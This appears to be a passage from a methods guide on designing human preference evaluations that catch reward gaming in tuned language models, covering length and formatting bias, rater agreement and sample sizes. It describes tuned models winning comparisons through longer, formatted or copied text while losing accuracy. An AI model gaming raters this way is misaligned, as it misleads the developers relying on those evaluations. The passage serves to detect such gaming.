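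Raters can compare two answers directly or score each one separately. Direct comparison is faster and seems more sensitive to differences in quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality by varying the prompt. Practising attorneys then chose the better of two documents in some cases, and in others scored a single document against criteria that legal experts had written for the task.

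The direct comparisons matched the intended order of quality 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for the scores from the criteria. The comparisons also took less than half as long. Since the intended order came from the prompts, attorneys who reacted to some superficial difference between the three levels would also have seemed accurate. The criteria scores were totals of points from a long list, so the result is not an argument against asking a single question about accuracy.

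Direct comparison may be easier to game than separate scoring. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested automatic judges on answers with irrelevant features that the judges tended to favor. Preferences between two answers flipped in about 35 percent of cases, but separate scores changed in only 9 percent. Nobody has shown that people react the same way, but seeing two answers side by side may plausibly draw their attention to any difference, whether or not it matters.

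More seriously, a single overall preference can hide a fall in accuracy, for example when raters compare a tuned model with its baseline on 100 factual prompts.

| Which answers are correct? | Prompts | Tuned model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Both, or neither | 75 | 48 |
| Only the baseline's | 20 | 10 |
| Only the tuned model's | 5 | 4 |
| **All prompts** | **100** | **62** |

The tuned model gives 15 fewer correct answers than the baseline but wins 62 percent of comparisons, perhaps because its answers are fuller or better written. When only the baseline is correct, raters still choose the tuned model half the time, either because they miss the error or because they think other qualities outweigh it.

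Even raters who read carefully may accept an error in exchange for better coverage. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, raters compared two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be without a mother who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered most of her worries but wrongly stated that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. The team picked this example to illustrate the conflict, so it does not show how often raters accept errors.

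To separate these qualities, Stiennon and colleagues also had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The instructions capped the accuracy score at 5 if a summary stated even a small detail that was not in the post. The tuned models scored higher than the supervised baselines on all four scales, especially coverage. The separate accuracy scale could have shown a drop in accuracy even if the overall score had risen.

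Scores on separate scales are not fully independent, because a rater's overall impression can influence each one. Yang and colleagues list this problem, called the halo effect, among the known weaknesses of scoring by criteria. Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters check only for errors while another gave overall preferences. This keeps a rater's stated preference from influencing the error check, although a confident tone in the text can still influence it.

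A reasonable design therefore uses direct comparison for the overall verdict and a separate accuracy question for each answer.

### What should raters see?

Raters should not know which model wrote which answer. Even with the names removed, a model tuned to use headings and emojis may be recognisable from its style. *Judging the Judges* (2026), in a small study of formatting with two annotators, shuffled the pairs and the position of the answers separately for each annotator, so that neither could learn to expect the formatted answer in a particular position. Members of the development team are poor raters because they may recognise the new model by its habits.

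Random order also protects against a preference for whichever answer comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of automatic judges, found that the first answer had an advantage in every language and on every criterion, averaged over the judges. Those judges were models, but if people share the preference to any degree, a fixed order could make a tuned model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose 20 percent of verdicts go to the first answer whatever it contains. A tuned model no better than its baseline would then win 60 percent of comparisons if it always came first.

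Randomising the order removes this advantage, but the careless verdicts still dilute the result. If $q$ is the share of verdicts that depend only on position and $w$ is the win rate among the others, the study will find

$$(1-q)\,w + \frac{q}{2}$$

If $q$ is 20 percent, a true win rate of 62 percent appears as about 60 percent. An automatic judge can compare each pair in both orders, as Weng and colleagues' judge did. People would remember the first comparison, so it is better to give the reversed pair to someone else.

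Annotators should see the answers as a user would. In the formatting study, they saw real headings and bold type instead of the symbols that produce them. Raw asterisks would have made the formatted answers look worse than they are.

*Access to sources* determines which errors raters can notice. Raters who cannot see the original document can judge whether a summary reads well, but not whether it is true to the document. Access can also make a true statement look false. The reference summaries for the news articles probably came from highlights on the news sites, and some contained facts missing from the article. Raters who had only the article thought those facts were made up.

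The order in which raters read the summary and its source also matters. Stiennon and colleagues had raters read each summary and write down what they took it to mean before seeing the original post. This revealed ambiguities that raters who already knew the story might have missed, because they could fill in what the summary failed to express. The procedure helps guard against a model that has learned to pack in key words at the expense of clear sentences.

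Raters should have enough *time* to do the check that the task requires. Three minutes was far too little for the long passages in the study by Wen and colleagues. Pay also affects how long raters spend. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. A developer should record and report how long each verdict took.

Asking raters to explain their choices in writing slows them down but makes surprising results easier to interpret. When raters preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the reference summaries, Stiennon and colleagues suspected a mistake. The raters' explanations made sense, so they concluded that the references were at fault. Written reasons can also reveal a new kind of gaming. If many raters praise the same closing phrase or the same invented statistic, the developer knows what to look for. Asking for a one-sentence reason on a random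 fifth of the comparisons would limit the delay.

### How should ties count?

Raters often find two answers equally good, especially when tuning has changed little. If they have to choose anyway, they may choose based on small, irrelevant differences. Automatic judges seem to do this too. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. Allowing ties keeps such choices out of the win rate, but the developer then has to decide how to count the ties.

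Weng and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model with its starting model on 150 prompts from three of their benchmarks. Three people without special expertise and four automatic judges evaluated the same pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. The table shows the majority verdicts as percentages, followed by win rates calculated from them in two common ways.

| | Tuned model wins | Tie | Tuned model loses | Win rate, tie as half a win | Win rate, ties left out |
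|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.7 | 40.7 | 8.7 | 71.0 | 85.4 |
| Automatic judges | 63.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 75.0 | 82.6 |

People preferred the tuned model almost six times as often as the starting model, but someone who saw only the 50.7 percent might think they were indifferent. Whether people or the judges favoured the tuned model more also depends on how ties are counted. The judges did if a tie counts as half a win, but people did if ties are left out.

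Counting a tie as half a win is usually better for detecting reward gaming than leaving ties out. It uses every prompt, and a model that changes nothing on most prompts gets a win rate close to 50 percent. Leaving ties out counts only the prompts where raters saw a difference, which exaggerates the effect of a modest change. Publishing the shares of wins, ties and losses lets readers calculate either figure.

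Ties from people and from judges may also mean different things. Weng and colleagues recorded a tie when a judge's verdict changed after the answers swapped places, so some of the judges' ties reflect inconsistency. People chose a tie when the answers were comparable or neither was clearly better.

### How strongly do people favour length and formatting?

Making answers longer is the most familiar way to raise a proxy score, and it can also raise a human win rate. Ferrara and colleagues analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 crowdworkers and experts compared answers. They excluded ties, which were 26 percent of the judgments, leaving 30,847. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people chose the longer one 73 percent of the time. When only one answer had Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, people favoured that answer about as strongly.

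These figures overstate any bias, because longer and better-organised answers often contain more useful material. In the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, a language model had rewritten both answers, so any general effect of rewriting cancelled out. Human approval instead tended to fall slightly as a feature increased, with an average correlation of −0.12 across the five features. For a reward model, the average was +0.36.

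The formatting study in *Judging the Judges* supports the same conclusion. The two annotators chose the formatted version in 57 percent of 60 verdicts, which is not enough to rule out that they had no preference. On the same 30 pairs, four of five automatic judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the annotators did.

Model judges vary in whether they favour long answers more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than the human annotators did, but two small models favoured them about 2 points less. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 test cases. In 248 of these, it picked a long answer over a concise one that people preferred. This is a clear tendency, but a preference for length cannot explain the other 171 disagreements.

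Human preferences also vary with the setting. Among the languages in *PRIMEAPE*, annotators favoured longer answers most often in Hindi, choosing them 85.6 percent of the time when they judged relevance. A developer should therefore measure the effect of length in their own study instead of using a figure from another one.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Stiennon and colleagues faced this problem because their tuned models wrote longer summaries than the baselines. They estimated that, at 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the models trained on human feedback and those trained only by imitation. Correcting for length lowered the tuned model's win rate against the reference summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65 percent.

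The correction uses logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one or more measurements. In its simplest form,

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{win}) = a + b\,\Delta L, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the length of the tuned model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. The coefficient $b$ measures how much extra length improves the odds of winning, and $a$ measures the tuned model's advantage at equal length. To get the adjusted win rate, the developer fits the formula to all the comparisons and then sets $\Delta L$ to zero.

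Suppose the tuned model wins 62 percent of comparisons, its answers are always 100 tokens longer than the baseline's, and earlier comparisons gave $b$ = 0.3 per 100 tokens. With this coefficient, an answer that is 100 tokens longer and otherwise equal would win 57 percent of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. The logit of 0.62 is $\log(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.49.
2. Subtracting the effect of 100 extra tokens leaves 0.49 − 0.30 = 0.19.
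3. Turning 0.19 back into a probability gives about 0.55.

The adjusted win rate is about 55 percent. The preference margin shrinks from 12 points to 5, so more than half of the apparent gain was associated with length. When the length difference varies from prompt to prompt, the developer should fit $a$ and $b$ to the individual comparisons, because using the average difference is only approximate.

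The coefficient in this example had to come from other comparisons. If every answer from the tuned model is 100 tokens longer than the baseline's, the study cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. It needs some pairs in which the tuned model's answer is about as long as the baseline's, or shorter. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to ensure that the lengths overlapped. They also fitted one regression to comparisons among many models, with a separate term for each model.

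Their regression used the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths instead of the difference in tokens. This makes sense when lengths vary widely, since 100 extra tokens are a larger change to a 50-token answer than to a 1,000-token one.

For scores on a scale, ordinary linear regression can adjust for length in the same way. The opening sentences of news articles scored 6.23 on average and were 161 characters longer than the reference summaries. Their scores rose by 0.34 for every 100 characters, so Stiennon and colleagues predicted a score of 5.68 at the length of the references. That is still slightly above the references' 5.54, but length accounts for most of the gap. The slope varied widely, from 0.14 per 100 characters for the reference summaries to 1.28 for one of the tuned models, so a single value of $b$ may fit some models badly.

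### When does the correction go too far?

The length correction also removes the part of a tuned model's lead that comes from real improvements requiring longer answers, such as including a necessary warning or answering the second half of a question. Stiennon and colleagues' models improved most on coverage, which naturally takes more words.

More votes would not solve this problem, as Ferrara and colleagues prove. In their model, the logit of the probability that annotator $k$ prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

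$$r_1 - r_2 + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)$$

where $r$ is the quality of an answer, $\delta$ is 1 if the answer has a given feature, such as being long, and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is the annotator's bias towards that feature. Now add any number $c$ to the quality of every long answer and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias. The two changes cancel, and every predicted vote stays the same. The votes can therefore show that one annotator likes length more than another does, but not whether their shared liking is a bias or a fair response to better answers.

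In the worked example, suppose that 0.2 of the 0.3 reflects useful content and only 0.1 reflects bias. Removing only the bias gives a logit of 0.39 and a win rate of about 60 percent, not 55. If all of the 0.3 reflects useful content, the raw 62 percent is right. A careful report gives both the raw and the fully corrected figures and, as long as raters do not dislike length for its own sake, treats them as the ends of a range.

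Extra evidence can narrow the range. Following Bharadwaj and colleagues, the developer can pad some of the baseline's answers without adding information and have raters compare them with the originals. The raters' preference for padded answers then gives an estimate of $b$ that is little affected by useful content. If raters dislike the padding, the developer has no reason to reduce the tuned model's win rate for bias. Raters can also score coverage separately to show whether the longer answers contain more of what the user needed.

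Matching the lengths is an alternative to regression. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) changed the AlpacaEval benchmark so that each answer is compared with a reference answer of similar length. The study tested models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO still improved the win rate, but by less than on the original benchmark. In a human study, the developer could draw several answers from the baseline and use the one closest in length to the tuned model's. This needs no formula, but like regression, it can remove real gains in coverage. It also makes the baseline's answers unrepresentative, since its longest ones may be its most rambling.

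Hu and colleagues also found that their judge did not favor answers for length alone. When they repeated GPT-4's answers three times, the longer versions lost to the originals. Prompting for detail raised the win rate, and prompting for concise answers lowered it. The judge apparently rewarded the added information, and a full correction for length would wrongly remove that part of the effect.

Correcting only for length also leaves the effect of formatting in place. Ferrara and colleagues tried a published method that penalises length during training. At its recommended strength, it shortened answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown to 70 percent, from 62 percent under ordinary DPO. A developer who picks models by length-corrected win rate could cause a similar shift, because formatting would still earn votes. Adding a formatting term to the regression corrects for this,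 but raises the same question of how much of the effect is deserved.

A direct test is to show some raters the original answers and others plain-text versions. If the tuned model's lead disappears in plain text, the lead depended on formatting. Whether that counts as gaming depends on the task. A table can make a comparison of phone contracts much easier to follow, but headings don't make a two-sentence reply any clearer.

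## Who should rate, and what does their agreement show?

A win rate depends on the raters as well as the answers. Crowd workers, trained contractors, domain experts, users and researchers notice different faults, so a tuned model can beat its baseline with one group and lose to it with another.

### Raters who preferred copied sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Freelancers working through the labelling company Scale AI read four summaries at a time and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 of these choices, many of which were collected while the language model was still training.

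The tuned model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news, skipping greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. But they preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the text, to the tuned model's on 55 percent of posts and 60 percent of articles.

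This is partly because the researchers told raters to penalise invented information but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found that 26 and 29 of the tuned model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had only imitated the references. The raters were therefore rewarding accuracy, but that did not seem enough to explain why they preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters mainly looked for copying because it was a quick way to check a summary.

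The human win rates could not reveal this shortcut because the same pool of raters had supplied the training data under the same instructions. A developer should therefore have at least some of the answers rated by people whose choices were not used to train the reward model.

### What the next project changed

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues tried to bring raters' judgments closer to the researchers' own. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for the other raters. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

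The checks continued after the raters were trained. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls. Between 10 and 20 percent of each rater's comparisons came from a common pool, so the team could measure agreement and discuss disagreements with the raters. The team dismissed the weakest performers. It collected ratings in large batches between rounds of model training. In the 2019 project, a careless worker's choices had sometimes reached the reward model before anyone noticed.

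Raters' standards can also drift over a long project. To detect this, most batches included comparisons between the baseline and the reference summaries. The preference rate for these comparisons should stay the same if standards don't drift, and it stayed roughly constant.

On pairs of summaries from the smaller baseline, trained raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (standard error 2 points), about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 percent, standard error 4 points). When researchers had discussed the comparisons first, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Discussion may have settled what counts as a good summary, or some researchers may have deferred to their colleagues.

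Raters trained this closely judge by the researchers' own idea of quality. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance and put clarity above accuracy. A team that put accuracy above clarity might have found different win rates. Ouyang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the preferences of InstructGPT's raters depended partly on the instructions, on being paid, and on who had given them the task.

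### Five kinds of rater

| Raters | What they are well placed to notice | Cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Non-answers, repetition, unclear writing | Low | Quick shortcuts, such as rewarding length |
| Trained contractors | Departures from written instructions | Moderate, plus the researchers' time | The developer's idea of quality |
| Domain experts | Subtle errors and stale style | High, and few are available | Professional taste |
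| Ordinary users | Whether the answer met their own need | Very low per vote | A liking for agreement and flattery |
| The researchers | Faults they already suspect | Their own time | Hope that their method works |

Pay varies widely even within one group. A survey by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, found that US data workers earn a median of $15 an hour. Some contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers earn more than $50. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, these contractors sum up the user's aim in a sentence, compare four answers, note at least three points on which the answers meet or miss the expected behaviour, score each answer from 1 to 7, and justify their choice in writing.

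Expert time is expensive even for small projects. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had academics record how 41 papers described 72 annotation tasks. They estimate the personnel cost at about €6,300, or almost €90 per task.

Researchers can rate outputs at no extra cost, but outsiders find their verdicts the least convincing. Ziegler and colleagues routinely rated outputs themselves because they trusted their own effort, but they were uneasy about publishing the results and reported only the accuracy check.

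### Experts and lay readers on the same answers

The choice of raters can reverse a result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three language models and a group of trained writers to imitate the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 people from leading creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them.

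For writing quality, the study's odds ratios correspond to the models winning about 27 percent of the time among trained writers and 57 percent among general readers. Trained writers, but not general readers, marked down text that an AI detector recognised easily, and clichés explained part of this effect. A developer who tuned a model for fiction and asked only general readers to rate it could therefore miss an increase in clichés.

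The trained writers had written the human excerpts, so they were not neutral either. Nobody judged their own work, but they may have favoured the style they had learned. They did not reject AI text on principle, though. When the researchers trained ChatGPT on a single author's complete works, the trained writers preferred its text in 58 percent of quality comparisons, and general readers preferred it in 70 percent.

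Non-experts can also be too generous. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts on 21 aspects of supportive messages. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of them. The paper suggests that they may have judged what a message seemed to intend instead of what it expressed.

Crowd workers and experts differ less on everyday prompts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. For the whole dataset, the share of opposite winners could be from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending on how split votes are counted.

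Most of these reversals cancelled out in the averages. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed a model's win rate by −2.1 to +2.8 points, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same. A shift of this size hardly matters if a tuned model wins 65 percent of comparisons, but it could erase the model's lead if it wins only 52 percent.

Automatic judges tend to agree more with non-experts than with experts. Each of the three open-weight judges Jha tested agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found the same tendency among 11 older models on tasks with graded scores. They suggest that non-experts and language models may both rely on surface features, but call this speculative. If they are right, crowd workers are a less independent check than experts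 on a model tuned against an automatic judge.

### Raters who use a chatbot

A human evaluation loses its independence if raters ask a language model which answer is better. Their verdicts then repeat that model's preferences, including any that the tuned model has learned to exploit.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers on a summarisation task had used a language model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowds reported seeing answers written by a language model. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work.

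Better-paid contractors also use AI to do their training work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several people working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. According to IBTimes Australia's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, guidelines forbid reviewers to use AI detectors because these are unreliable. Reviewers look instead for a pattern of signs, such as repetitive phrasing and very quick answers. The reports show that the problem exists but do not give a rate.

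Most of this evidence concerns written text. A click on "answer A" has no writing style to examine, so misuse is harder to detect in a study that collects only preferences. Asking raters for a short written explanation gives reviewers something to check, but it also gives raters another reason to use a chatbot.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports that asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half, from around 30 percent. To detect such use, a developer can compare each rater's verdicts with those of popular automatic judges. An unusually close match is a reason to look further, though a careful rater may agree with a good judge without using a language model.

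Openly showing raters a model's verdict does not solve the problem. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers were more likely to choose a label when they saw that a language model had suggested it.

### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters compare a tuned model with its baseline on the same 100 prompts:

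| | Rater 2 prefers tuned model | Rater 2 prefers baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 prefers tuned model** | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| **Rater 1 prefers baseline** | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 25 = 75 prompts, so raw agreement is 75 percent. But two people who answered at random would also agree on some prompts. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

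Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater chose each model as often as they actually did, but on random prompts. In the example, both raters would prefer the tuned model on 0.65 × 0.60 = 39 percent of prompts and the baseline on 0.35 × 0.40 = 14 percent, so $p_e$ is 0.53. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

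*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were pooled and paired at random. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.25 and $D_e$ is about 0.47, so the result is again 0.47. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Like weighted versions of kappa, it can count a disagreement between scores of 6 and 7 as less serious than one between 1 and 7.

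Kappa can be low simply because one model is much better. If 20 prompts in the table moved from "both prefer the baseline" to "both prefer the tuned model", raw agreement would stay at 75 percent, but $p_e$ would rise to 0.71 and kappa would fall to 0.14. A report should give raw agreement and the win rate alongside kappa.

Correcting for chance also makes the two summarisation projects easier to compare, because raters choosing at random would agree 25 percent of the time with four options and 50 percent with two. The kappas below assume that random raters would choose each option equally often.

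| Who agrees with whom | 2019, best of four: raw | Kappa | 2020, better of two: raw | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two raters | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

The researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, but the raters agreed with the researchers much more in the second. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the mix of summaries differed. The main text of the 2019 paper also reports 46 percent agreement between raters and researchers, while its detailed results report 38 percent. Even with the higher figure, kappa would have roughly doubled between the two projects.

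### Why agreement does not prove that raters are right

If every rater chose the longer answer, they would agree perfectly, but their ratings wouldn't measure quality. Agreement can also rise because raters had the same training, used the same chatbot or were persuaded by the same wrong answers. In the 2019 project, raters may have agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut, but the difference could have been due to chance.

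Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and automatic judges may also agree because similar biases affect both, and that human raters sometimes need checking too. Only a comparison with ground truth, or with people who are unlikely to have the same bias, can test for shared bias.

Low agreement does not prove that raters were careless. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of answers on which people had disagreed, taken from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another public dataset. It traced more than 75 percent of the disagreements to influences such as unclear prompts, length and complexity. Length played a part in 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 percent. For a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the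 other 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either.

Raters who often disagree about individual answers can still give a clear overall result. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers as a group clearly favoured the models, although their kappa on writing quality was only 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained writers. Averaging brings out what such raters have in common. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay raters of emotional-support answers agreed weakly with one another, at 0.08 to 0.27 on three scales, but their average ratings matched the experts' average more closely, at 0.41 to 0.53.

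An average can also hide a split among raters. If half of them love a tuned model's long answers and half hate them, the win rate is 50 percent, the same as if tuning had changed nothing. Preference tuning can cause such a split, because the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. The developer should check win rates for separate groups of raters as well as the total.

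The developer can separate taste from carelessness by showing raters some of the same pairs again after a few weeks. Someone who keeps choosing the short answer has a preference, while someone whose choices change at random is making errors. Ziegler and colleagues suggest another remedy, asking raters to describe a problem with an answer instead of ranking several answers. Two people may disagree about which problem is worse but accept that both are real.

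### How random error shrinks the margin

Suppose the tuned model is truly better on a share $p$ of prompts, and raters reverse the correct preference with probability $e$, whichever model is better. The observed win rate is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Random error therefore multiplies the preference margin by $1-2e$. If $e$ is 0.2, the factor is 0.6, and a true win rate of 56 percent appears as 53.6 percent. The number of judgments needed to detect a margin is proportional to the inverse square of that margin, so the study needs $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many judgments.

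Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of the error. Two raters with independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their raw agreement is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad (1-2e)^2 = 2A-1$$

The number of judgments needed therefore rises by a factor of $1/(2A-1)$. For two-way choices with an even chance of either verdict, $2A-1$ is also Cohen's kappa. Stiennon and colleagues measured 73 percent agreement among raters in their main evaluation, which would mean an error rate of about 16 percent and 2.2 times as many judgments as perfect raters would need. This assumes that each pair has one right verdict and that raters' errors are independent. Differences of taste make the estimated error too high, and shared biases make it too low.

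Random error with $e$ below 0.5 can hide an improvement, but it cannot by itself make a worse model win, as a shared bias can.

Choosing at random in a tenth of the verdicts shrinks the margin by a tenth, while deliberately reversing the same share shrinks it by a fifth. One contractor quoted by IBTimes Australia admitted to sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose.

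### Selecting and dropping raters

A short test of the actual task is a better way to select raters than asking about their expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5 percent of the time, other crowd workers 69.0 percent, and locally recruited student annotators 80.8 percent. The workers probably found the platform's question about expertise unclear.

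*Attention checks*, which catch people who are not reading, do not guarantee reliable ratings. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used such checks on its crowd workers, yet a typical worker's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others (alpha of 0.32). OpenAI's o3 agreed more closely with the workers' average (0.58). When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3. They suspect that the workers lacked knowledge or time.

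*Hidden test items* can measure skill as well as attention, depending on which items are chosen. For the 2019 project, Scale AI used items on which several trusted raters had agreed. These items screen out careless workers, but not workers who take the same shortcut as the trusted raters. The items also came from the untuned model, so workers could learn to tell them apart from real tasks as tuning changed the other summaries. Items that have ground truth and are made from the tuned model's own answers avoid both problems.

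Pay needs to cover the time that careful work takes. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had a time estimate for their tasks said it was often too short for accurate work. A contractor writing in The Spinoff described instructions that kept changing without warning and a company that cut the time it paid for at the full rate. A developer who hires through an agency should ask how much the raters are paid and how long they have for each task, since the developer can't work out either from the agency's price.

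Finally, the developer should set the rules for dropping raters in advance, along with the other design choices. For example, it could exclude anyone who fails more than two of ten items where the right choice is obvious, or who typically gives a verdict in less time than it takes to read both answers.

Disagreeing with the majority is a poor reason to exclude a rater. Such exclusions remove minority tastes and overstate how much the raters agreed. They may not improve the data either. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with low agreement did not make their reward model more accurate. Suspected chatbot use is hard to prove, so excluding people for it risks losing honest work. The safest course is to report the win rate with and without the excluded raters.

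## How many judgments are enough?

A human evaluation can expose reward gaming only if it has enough judgments to distinguish a real difference from chance. The number needed depends mainly on the smallest difference the developer wants to detect, and halving that difference requires four times as many judgments.

### From a preference margin to a sample size

Suppose raters compare a tuned model with its baseline on $n$ prompts, with one verdict per prompt. The true win rate is $\tfrac12 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the preference margin. Unless the true rate is far from 50 percent, the observed win rate varies around it with a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The sample size then follows from two requirements:

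1. *Significance.* At the usual 5 percent level, a win rate counts as different from 50 percent if it is more than 1.96 standard errors away. Two equally good models will produce such a result in 5 percent of studies.
2. *Power*, the chance that a study finds a difference that exists. An estimate falls more than 1.28 standard errors below the true value only 10 percent of the time. For 90 percent power, the true margin must therefore be 1.28 standard errors beyond the significance threshold.

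The margin has to equal 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors, which gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends this formula for planning human evaluations.

| True win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,910 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 56% | 545 | 730 |
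| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |

Solving for the margin instead gives the minimum detectable effect, about $1.62/\sqrt{n}$ at 90 percent power. With 100 judgments, this effect is 16 points, so the study will usually detect a win rate of 66 percent but may well miss one of 60 percent. With 1,000 judgments, it is about 5 points.

A study that is too small can mislead even when its result is significant. With 100 judgments and a true win rate of 55 percent, a study will reach significance less than one time in five. When it does, the observed win rate will be about 60 percent or more, at least twice the true margin over 50 percent.

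Ties increase the number of comparisons needed, because the formula counts only verdicts that favour one model. If 40 percent of comparisons end in a tie, detecting a 60 percent win rate among the rest takes 263/0.6, or about 440 comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win takes the same number, because it shrinks the margin but also makes the verdicts less variable, and the two effects cancel out.

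The developer can use the proxy score to estimate how large a margin the human evaluation needs to detect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model predicts a win rate of $\sigma(r_{\text{tuned}} - r_{\text{baseline}})$ on each prompt, and the average over all prompts is the win rate that human judges should produce if the score is right. Large claimed gains take few judgments to check, since about 50 are enough to distinguish a predicted 73 percent from 50 percent. The developer should first test on ordinary pairs whether the reward model's predictions match human win rates, because the model may be overconfident.

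### How large are real margins?

Lee measured margins for the 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 votes each, excluding ties. Six pairs (17.6 percent) had margins of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, which takes about 506 votes to detect. The median across all 34 pairs was 0.32, for which 26 votes are enough. These data do not support the abstract's statement that most comparisons have small margins. On BigCodeArena, where voters see what the models' programs do when run, 41 percent of comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less.

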